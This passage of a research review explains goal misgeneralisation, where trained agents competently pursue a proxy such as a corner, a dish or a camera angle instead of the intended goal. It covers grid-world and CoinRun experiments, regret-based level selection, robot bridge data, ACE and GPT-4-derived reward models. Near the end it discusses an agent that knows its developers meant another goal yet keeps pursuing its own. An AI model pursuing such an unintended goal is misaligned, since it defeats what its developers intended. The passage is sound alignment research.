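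The researchers trained the agents with PPO under domain randomisation, which draws new levels from a fixed, varied distribution throughout training. They varied α from 0.001 to 10 per cent and added agents at 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

The agents misgeneralised until α reached about 10 per cent in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. Below these values, agents still did well on ordinary levels and reached the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had the general skill but pursued the wrong goal.

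The change is gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent per setting in Cheese in the Corner, moving the cheese to each of 122 positions while keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. With a higher α, the agent reached the cheese in more of these positions. Some agents had blind spots, where they failed despite succeeding elsewhere. The threshold therefore marks where average performance becomes good, and an agent above it may still miss the cheese in some positions.

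Raising α to 100 per cent is not always best. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse on levels with few keys and many chests. They needed both kinds to learn when a key is worth fetching.

### Why the thresholds differ

Cheese on a Dish provides the clearest evidence that the required share of distinguishing levels depends partly on how salient the objects are in the picture, even when the rules and the reward stay the same. In the main experiment, six channels mark the position of the dish and only one marks the cheese. The extra channels add no information, but they make the dish easier for the network to detect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained further agents with different numbers of dish channels. With one dish channel, agents were fairly robust even at small values of α, and additional channels made them much more likely to follow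 the dish.

No channel marks the corner, so salience in this sense can't explain why Cheese in the Corner needs more distinguishing levels than Cheese on a Dish. But the corner is in the same place in every maze, so the network can head for it without detecting anything. The agent learns to go anywhere else only from the distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the dish's position varies, so the agent must learn to find a marked object anywhere in a maze, and it can apply much of that skill to finding the cheese.

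How much reward the agent loses by making a mistake probably matters as well. In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first loses the whole reward. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse can still come across the cheese after visiting the corner. In Keys and Chests, collecting unnecessary keys mainly delays opening the chests. According to the earlier formula, the required share should fall as the loss from a mistake grows. The order of the measured thresholds agrees with this, but the experiments did not vary this loss separately from the other differences between the games.

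Training length also shifts the threshold. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training with domain randomisation from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. At α = 0.1 per cent, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising. At lower values of α, more training brought diminishing returns. The researchers relate the improvement to Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε.

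Another way to understand this result is to count the distinguishing levels that an agent meets. Training used 256 parallel games and updated the policy after every 128 steps in each. If each game starts one new level per update, 200 million steps include about 1.56 million levels.

| α | Training steps | Distinguishing levels met | Outcome in Cheese on a Dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 15,600 | Agents follow the cheese |
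| 0.1% | 200 million | 1,560 | Agents still misgeneralise |
| 0.1% | 1,500 million | 11,700 | Agents gradually stop misgeneralising |
| 0.01% | 1,500 million | 1,170 | Longer training helps little |

The two successful settings involve more than 10,000 distinguishing levels and the two unsuccessful ones fewer than 2,000. This suggests that the number of such levels may matter as much as their share. At α = 0.01 per cent, the agents may not have trained long enough, since even after 1,500 million steps they had seen fewer distinguishing levels than the number that was insufficient at 0.1 per cent. It doesn't follow that only the count matters, because the ordinary levels between the distinguishing ones keep rewarding agents for following the proxy. The extended experiment also used only three random seeds.

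A count of distinguishing levels from the grid worlds does not carry over to CoinRun. In CoinRun, 2,000 levels with moved coins were enough for a large improvement, but Langosco and colleagues used a fixed set of levels, so their agents could attempt each one many times. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was also ten times that in the grid worlds, and their limit on how far PPO can move an action's probability was twice as wide. Their agents may therefore have learned more from each distinguishing level. The training method helps determine how many distinguishing levels an agent needs, as in the linear example with a weight penalty, where a larger λ raised the required share.

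Measured thresholds range from about 1 to 10 per cent in games that share most of their rules and use the same network design, so a threshold from one game is a poor guide to another. Using any of these thresholds also assumes that developers already know how to make distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable in them. Where such levels are hard to find, methods that select levels by regret can make better use of the few that exist.

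### The same problem in robot demonstrations

Robot developers face a related question when they combine recordings from many laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies that learn by imitating the actions in recorded demonstrations. This training uses no reward, but a policy can still rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right action.

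Many such policies train on Open X-Embodiment, which contains more than a million recorded episodes. Xing and colleagues examined a version with 27 sub-datasets, each from a different source. They found that pictures and instructions vary far less within each sub-dataset than in common image datasets, and that the pictures in different sub-datasets hardly overlap. A policy can therefore often recognise a recording's source from its background or camera angle, which narrows down the likely task.

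In one test, three policies trained on this collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three picked up a drink can instead. The spoon task and the can task came from different sub-datasets, so the policies seem to have responded to something in the scene rather than to the instruction.

To measure the tie between the relevant and irrelevant features, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information. Let u be what should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v be what should not, such as the camera angle. The measure is

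Ī(u, v) = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where I is the mutual information and H is the entropy, here measured in bits. A feature with one possible value has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with four equally common values has 2 bits. The measure is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each completely determines the other.

Suppose that a dataset consists of two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of u or v, and that u and v are independent within each. The paper proves that

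Ī(u, v) = 4 / (D + 4),

where D is the sum of the entropies of u and v within both sub-datasets. The formula follows from counting bits. The camera angle reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from and nothing else, so I is exactly 1 bit. H(u) is that 1 bit plus the average entropy of u within the sub-datasets, and the same applies to H(v). Adding them gives 2 + D/2, and dividing 2 by this gives the formula.

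With one object and one camera angle per sub-dataset, D is 0 and the measure is 1, so the angle alone identifies the object. With four equally common objects and four angles in each, D is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The angle still provides 1 bit of information about the object, because it narrows the eight possible objects to four. Diversity within separate sub-datasets therefore makes the camera angle insufficient for choosing the action, so the policy must use other information as well, but the angle and the object remain correlated.

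Overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the tie itself. For this case the paper gives an upper limit,

Ī(u, v) ≤ (4 − O) / (D + 4 − O),

where O measures the overlap and ranges from 0 for none to 4 for complete overlap in both u and v. At O = 4, the limit is 0.

### Bridges and misleading variety

Xing and colleagues tested these predictions in LIBERO, a simulated environment with a robot arm. Each training set had two halves, one pairing certain camera angles with certain object positions and the other pairing different angles with different positions. The tests swapped the pairings. They measured the success rate and had human judges rate to what extent each policy performed the task that usually went with the camera angle.

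Policies relied less on the camera angle when each half was more varied and when the halves differed less from each other. All three policies tested, including one already trained on large robot datasets, went from no success to some success. They stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. However, more object positions did not reduce the problem for a policy that received no language instructions.

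When the researchers raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, one policy's success in the swapped tests dropped to zero. This change also raises Ī. For ten equally common tasks, five in each half, using one angle per half means that the angle gives 1 bit of information about the task, and Ī is 2 / (3.32 + 1), or about 0.46. With one angle per task, the angle identifies the task completely and Ī is 1. The dataset contains more camera angles, but they do not vary independently of the tasks.

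The researchers then trained π0, a robot policy pretrained on large datasets, to control a real arm. During training, each of two instructions always came with its own camera angle. When they swapped the angles in testing, π0 often did the task that matched the angle instead of the one it was instructed to do. The researchers tried two remedies. One was to add recordings of a third object from both angles, which they call a bridge. The other was to use an image generator to recreate every picture from the opposite angle.

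| Training data | Reliance on the camera angle (0 to 1) | Success in swapped tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both angles | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated pictures from the opposite angle | 0.15 | 0.55 |

If the third object makes up half of each set, Ī falls from 1 to 0.4. Each camera angle now appears with two different tasks, so the policy has to use the instruction to choose between them.

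The test shows the first object from the second angle and the second object from the first, and no recording, including the bridge recordings, contains either combination. The policy still did much better on these combinations because the bridge recordings made the proxy unreliable. This is encouraging for developers who can't anticipate every situation, though the result comes from a small experiment with one robot arm. According to Shah and colleagues, a core difficulty of diverse training is that developers must foresee all the relevant kinds of variety. Bridge data reduces the number of combinations they have to record, but they still need to know that the camera angle is a possible proxy.

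Xing and colleagues changed only the data, so it remains open whether regularisation or a different network design would make policies less likely to rely on the camera angle when it is correlated with the task in the recordings.

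## Training methods for when distinguishing levels are rare or missing

The robot developers who recorded bridge data already suspected that the camera angle was a proxy. Often nobody knows in advance which proxy an agent will adopt, and the levels that would correct it may be very rare. Regret-based training automatically searches for levels with high regret, which is the return an optimal policy would get in a level minus the return the current policy gets there. An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret wherever doing so reduces its reward, so the search can find those levels without any information about the proxy.

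### Searching for high regret

The agent learns by PPO as before, while a second program, called the adversary, chooses the levels. The adversary keeps a store of levels, called the buffer, and works in a loop:

1. It generates a batch of new levels from the training distribution. The agent plays them but does not learn from them.
2. It estimates the agent's regret in each new level and keeps those with the highest estimates, discarding levels with lower ones.
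3. It draws a batch from the buffer, favouring high regret, and the agent trains on it.
4. It updates the estimates for the levels the agent has just played and starts again.

Suppose a mouse in Cheese in the Corner has learned to go to the top left corner and stay there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a discount of 0.999, so cheese d steps away is worth at most 0.999^(d − 1). The table shows four levels the adversary might generate.

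| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 15 steps away | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0 |
| The same, but the mouse gets lost in one attempt out of ten | 0.986 | 0.887 | 0.099 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 12 steps away | 0.989 | 0 | 0.989 |
| Cheese behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The level with the misplaced cheese has ten times the regret of the next one. Even if only one new level in a hundred is like this, it goes to the top of the buffer, and the agent trains on it repeatedly. Once the agent has learned to fetch the cheese there, the regret on that level falls and other levels take its place.

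The last row shows why the adversary selects levels with high regret rather than low return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used low return instead in a further experiment, unsolvable levels made up about 80 per cent of the buffer for most training distributions, compared with about 18 per cent of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents hardly ever received a reward and did badly even on ordinary levels.

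### The minimax-regret guarantee

The ideal behind this kind of training is to find the policy π that minimises

max over all level distributions Λ of G(π, Λ),

where G(π, Λ) is the policy's average regret on levels drawn from Λ. This is the minimax-regret objective. It judges a policy by the distribution that is worst for that policy, whereas standard training judges it by one fixed distribution.

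Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best possible average return in deployment. The proof has three steps:

- The deployment distribution is one of those the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret in deployment is no higher than its worst-case regret.
- The policy's worst-case regret is at most ε above the lowest value any policy can achieve.
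- That lowest value is zero, because a policy that can see the whole level can play optimally in each one.

Regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. This bound does not depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, because the maximum covers every possible level, however rarely the generator produces it. In the earlier example for Theorem 1, a policy that pursued only the proxy passed standard training with ε at 0.05 and lost more than half of the achievable return in deployment. Under the minimax objective with the same ε, the loss can't exceed 0.05.

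Conversely, a policy whose return is within ε of the best under every distribution is within ε of the minimax optimum. If the adversary finds only a distribution whose regret is within η of the maximum, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

The third step of the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun. Suppose that two levels look the same at the start, with the coin behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and that the agent has time to open only one door. The best it can do is choose at random, for an average regret of 0.5. Its worst-case regret therefore can't fall below 0.5, so reducing a regret of 0.4 in ordinary levels doesn't improve the objective. For such environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, in which the bound is ε plus this unavoidable regret, minus any part of it that is also unavoidable in deployment.

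### Replaying levels and editing them

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate the ideal, both with a buffer of 4,096 levels. Prioritised level replay follows the loop described above, so it can use only levels that the generator has produced. ACCEL (short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") adds a step after the agent trains on a batch. It makes 12 small random changes to each level and estimates the agent's regret on the edited levels. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but never moved the cheese. Editing one distinguishing level could therefore produce many others with the cheese in the same place.

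Both methods need an estimate of regret, which in turn requires the best possible return in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of finding it:

- **The exact method** solves the level. In the two cheese games, an algorithm calculates the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.
- **The sampled method** uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. It works in any game, but it can be badly wrong. If the mouse has never touched the misplaced cheese in the table, its best return is 0 and its average is 0, so the estimated regret is 0 as well and the most useful level looks worthless. A single accidental success would raise the estimate to nearly 1.

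The exact method requires a solution to every training level, which developers of complex systems rarely have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included it to simulate estimators better than those available today.

### Results in the grid worlds

In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with domain randomisation needed about 10 per cent of levels to be distinguishing before they learned the intended goal. With regret-based training, agents learned it at 1 per cent with every combination of method and estimator, and at lower shares with some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded which levels the adversary chose. In nearly all cases, distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the agent's training than of the generator's output, as the theory predicts.

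ACCEL with exact regret did best, performing well in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001 per cent. ACCEL generates about as many new levels as domain randomisation does, roughly 1.56 million in 200 million training steps, and only about 16 of them are distinguishing at the lowest α. In Cheese in the Corner, the edits never moved the cheese, so the agent would have trained with it in at most about 16 positions outside the corner. The agent still did well with the cheese anywhere in the maze, which suggests that an agent can generalise from a few positions if it trains on them often enough.

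Level replay with sampled regret was the least robust combination overall, but in Keys and Chests, ACCEL with sampled regret did even worse, falling behind domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels in this game have only three chests instead of ten, so an agent seldom achieves a high return in them by chance. The sampled method therefore underestimates the agent's regret in these levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility then became a disadvantage, because editing produces more of the levels with high estimated regret, even when the estimates are wrong.

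Making the dish more salient with extra channels misled agents under domain randomisation but made little difference under regret-based training. The adversary picked distinguishing levels equally often however many channels marked the dish. This makes sense because regret measures the reward an agent loses, whichever feature caused the loss.

Regret-based training took about twice as long on the same hardware, roughly 80 minutes per run instead of 40 in the cheese games, because the agent also plays levels it doesn't learn from. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation was still less effective at low α after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

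### When the generator makes no distinguishing levels

At α = 0, level replay has no distinguishing levels to find. The main version of ACCEL also fails, because its edits only turn ordinary levels into other ordinary levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of edit. In two versions, an edit could separate the cheese from the corner or the dish with probability α, so it cannot do so at α = 0. In a third, the last of the 12 edits placed the cheese at random or, in Keys and Chests, chose at random whether keys or chests would be scarce. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with either estimator, and could prevent goal misgeneralisation.

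Success at α = 0 depended on a person allowing edits to move the cheese. This requires less foresight than bridge data, since the developer does not have to know which proxy the agent follows, but the developer must still let the program vary the cheese's position. An ACCEL program for CoinRun that edited only platforms and saws would never place a coin in the middle of a level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the program has found them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The second assumption is easy to satisfy in a maze, where touching the cheese always gives 1 point. In a complex task, developers may never have checked what the reward function rewards in rare situations. Regret-based training could then make the agent's behaviour worse. If the reward function rewards the wrong thing in some rare level, an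 agent that behaves as intended there has high regret, and the adversary will train it on that level until it stops behaving as intended.

### Two hypotheses about the reward

Sometimes developers have levels in which the coin has moved, but no reward signal for them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma about training on the original levels in this case. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but clearly diverge elsewhere. If the training process can return any capable agent that does best in training, it can return one that pursues the wrong goal. Like Theorem 1, the lemma shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Any guarantee against this outcome therefore has to rest on something other than the training reward.

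Unrewarded pictures of the new situation are one such source. In CoinRun, two hypotheses about the reward agree on everything the agent has experienced and disagree on what it has not:

| Situation | Seen in training | Reward if the end counts | Reward if the coin counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end, touching the coin | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| In mid-level, no coin | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| In mid-level, touching the coin | No | 0 | 1 |
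| At the end, no coin | No | 1 | 0 |

One method is to train two predictors that both fit the rewarded data but give different answers on the unrewarded pictures. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) does this for classifiers by training one network with several outputs and penalising mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled data. It then uses a little extra information to choose among the outputs. It was designed for cases where the misleading feature predicts the training label perfectly. Common remedies for weaker correlations don't help there, because no training examples break the correlation. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) uses disagreement in a similar way and reports that networks trained without it used only the simplest feature.

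Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2023 with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which belongs to the British start-up Aligned AI. ACE received rewarded and unrewarded situations from ordinary CoinRun levels. Each situation consisted of two successive images with a grey bar that encoded the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. It mostly headed right, and it saved the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE used these data to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

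One option was a "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. The other was to show a person two pictures, each of a situation that one candidate scored highly, and have them choose the right one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

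| Agent | Coins collected |
|---|---|
| Script that moves and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, no human answer | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, one human answer | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a four-fold improvement, because the ACE agent beat the script by 16.20 points and the standard agent beat it by 3.63. The gain is smaller when measured by missed coins, since the ACE agent missed 28.30 per cent and the standard agent 40.87 per cent, a reduction of about 31 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on such levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses are due to a lack of skill.

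Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agents also practised in levels with moved coins. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the prudent agent presumably had the same practice and did worse. In one level, the ACE agent also jumped back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent stayed at the wall.

All these figures come from ACE's developers, who describe the algorithm as proprietary and disclose only that it uses unlabelled data and diversification. In Fortune (2023), the claim that ACE is much better at avoiding spurious connections came from Rebecca Gorman, the company's chief executive and one of the paper's authors. There seems to have been no independent replication since, and no successor from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the test with moved coins. Outsiders can't easily check the result without the algorithm.

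### Preferences from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) got the missing information from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. They used the maze game of Langosco and colleagues, in which the cheese is within a region at the top right during training and can be anywhere during testing.

The researchers trained an agent for two thirds of its 75 million steps, then paused and gave GPT-4 a description of the task and samples of the agent's paths written out as text. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4's response identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. Following GPT-4's suggestion, the researchers created mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 of the agent's paths in them and formed 1,800 pairs. They then used GPT-4 to choose the better path in each pair.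 Because it chose the second path in 56 per cent of cases and the first in 43 per cent, they queried it twice about every pair, reversing the order the second time.

From these choices they trained a reward model, a network that gives a number to each step. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of these numbers along two paths, the model's predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂)).

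The agent then completed its training in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the game's own reward. It earned more in the test than an agent that kept the original reward throughout in seven of the ten region sizes, and about the same in the other three. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese is always in the corner. Mixing the two rewards equally brought no gain for regions smaller than size 4. The comparison appears to use one agent of each kind per region size, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

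The failure at size 1 is expected, because the agent resumed training only in the original mazes. At that size, every path to the corner is also a path to the cheese, so no reward function can favour one goal over the other by scoring where the mouse ends up. At larger sizes, the cheese is often a few squares from the corner. The game's reward barely penalises a mouse for visiting the corner first, but a reward model can penalise it more. The method therefore strengthens a weak signal from distinguishing levels but does not replace a missing one. Nait El Barj and Sautory wanted to simulate a case where developers can't change the training environment, so they did not continue training in the new mazes. Using the reward model in those mazes, as Armstrong and colleagues did with theirs, might have helped even at size 1.

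The researchers also told GPT-4 in its instructions that the mouse should get to the cheese, so the decisive information about the intended goal came from them. GPT-4 only had to apply this goal to 1,800 pairs, which it could do despite being poor at the game. It classified 77 of 100 example paths correctly by whether they reached the cheese, when half of them did. It solved only 5 of 50 mazes, and those 5 all needed three moves or fewer. Current language models are much more capable, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

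Some work from 2026 aims only to predict the problem, as Brown and Young do, or to recognise it early. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which people can read. In a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved, people could see from the tree, before any test, that the agent had not learned the general task. The agent then got stuck when the goal or lava moved. This is a failure of capability under the definitions used here, not the competent pursuit of a proxy.

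### Whether a capable agent would ask or test

One objection is that this applies only to simple agents. A more capable agent that saw a coin in mid-level for the first time would notice that its past rewards fit two different goals. It could then try both and see which one is rewarded, or ask a person. On this view, goal misgeneralisation should disappear as agents improve, since an agent that can't handle such an ambiguity is not capable enough to be dangerous.

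Asking for help when uncertain works only if the agent detects the coin. The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues studied in 2024 apparently did not represent the coin by the time it chose an action. They tested five measures of uncertainty as triggers for requesting help from an expert agent. All five did better than no help, but requesting help equally often at random moments did significantly better. An anomaly detector that monitored the agent's internal representation only matched random requests. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early, before the agent has run past the coin.

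Noticing the ambiguity may be the easier part, since GPT-4 usually noticed it in a game it could hardly play. The agent must also be able to use what it finds out. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents could not have carried the result of a test from one level to the next, because they had no memory and their weights no longer changed after training. Ordinary training also gives an agent no reason to investigate. When the coin is always at the end, stopping to check something else only delays the reward and so slightly reduces it.

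Even an agent with memory and a good understanding of its situation might not ask. The proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* constructs an agent that has a correct model of its environment and competently pursues the wrong goal everywhere. This agent could recognise that its training rewards fit two goals, and even that its developers meant the other one, but it would have no uncertainty about its own goal for a question to resolve. The objection assumes an agent that treats past rewards as evidence of what people want. Greater capability would help such an agent interpret that evidence, but would not by itself cause an agent that simply wants to reach the end of the level to start treating rewards this way.

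The prudent ACE agent, a crude example of a design that keeps both goals open, performs worse in the original game because touching the coin ends the episode. To satisfy both candidate rewards, it has to run to the end first and then find its way back. It collected 6.28 percentage points fewer coins than the agent whose developers had answered one question. Trying both goals is also safe only where a wrong attempt does little harm. In CoinRun, a wrong attempt wastes some time, but Trinh and colleagues are concerned with settings such as hospitals and construction sites, where an agent may have to ask before it acts.
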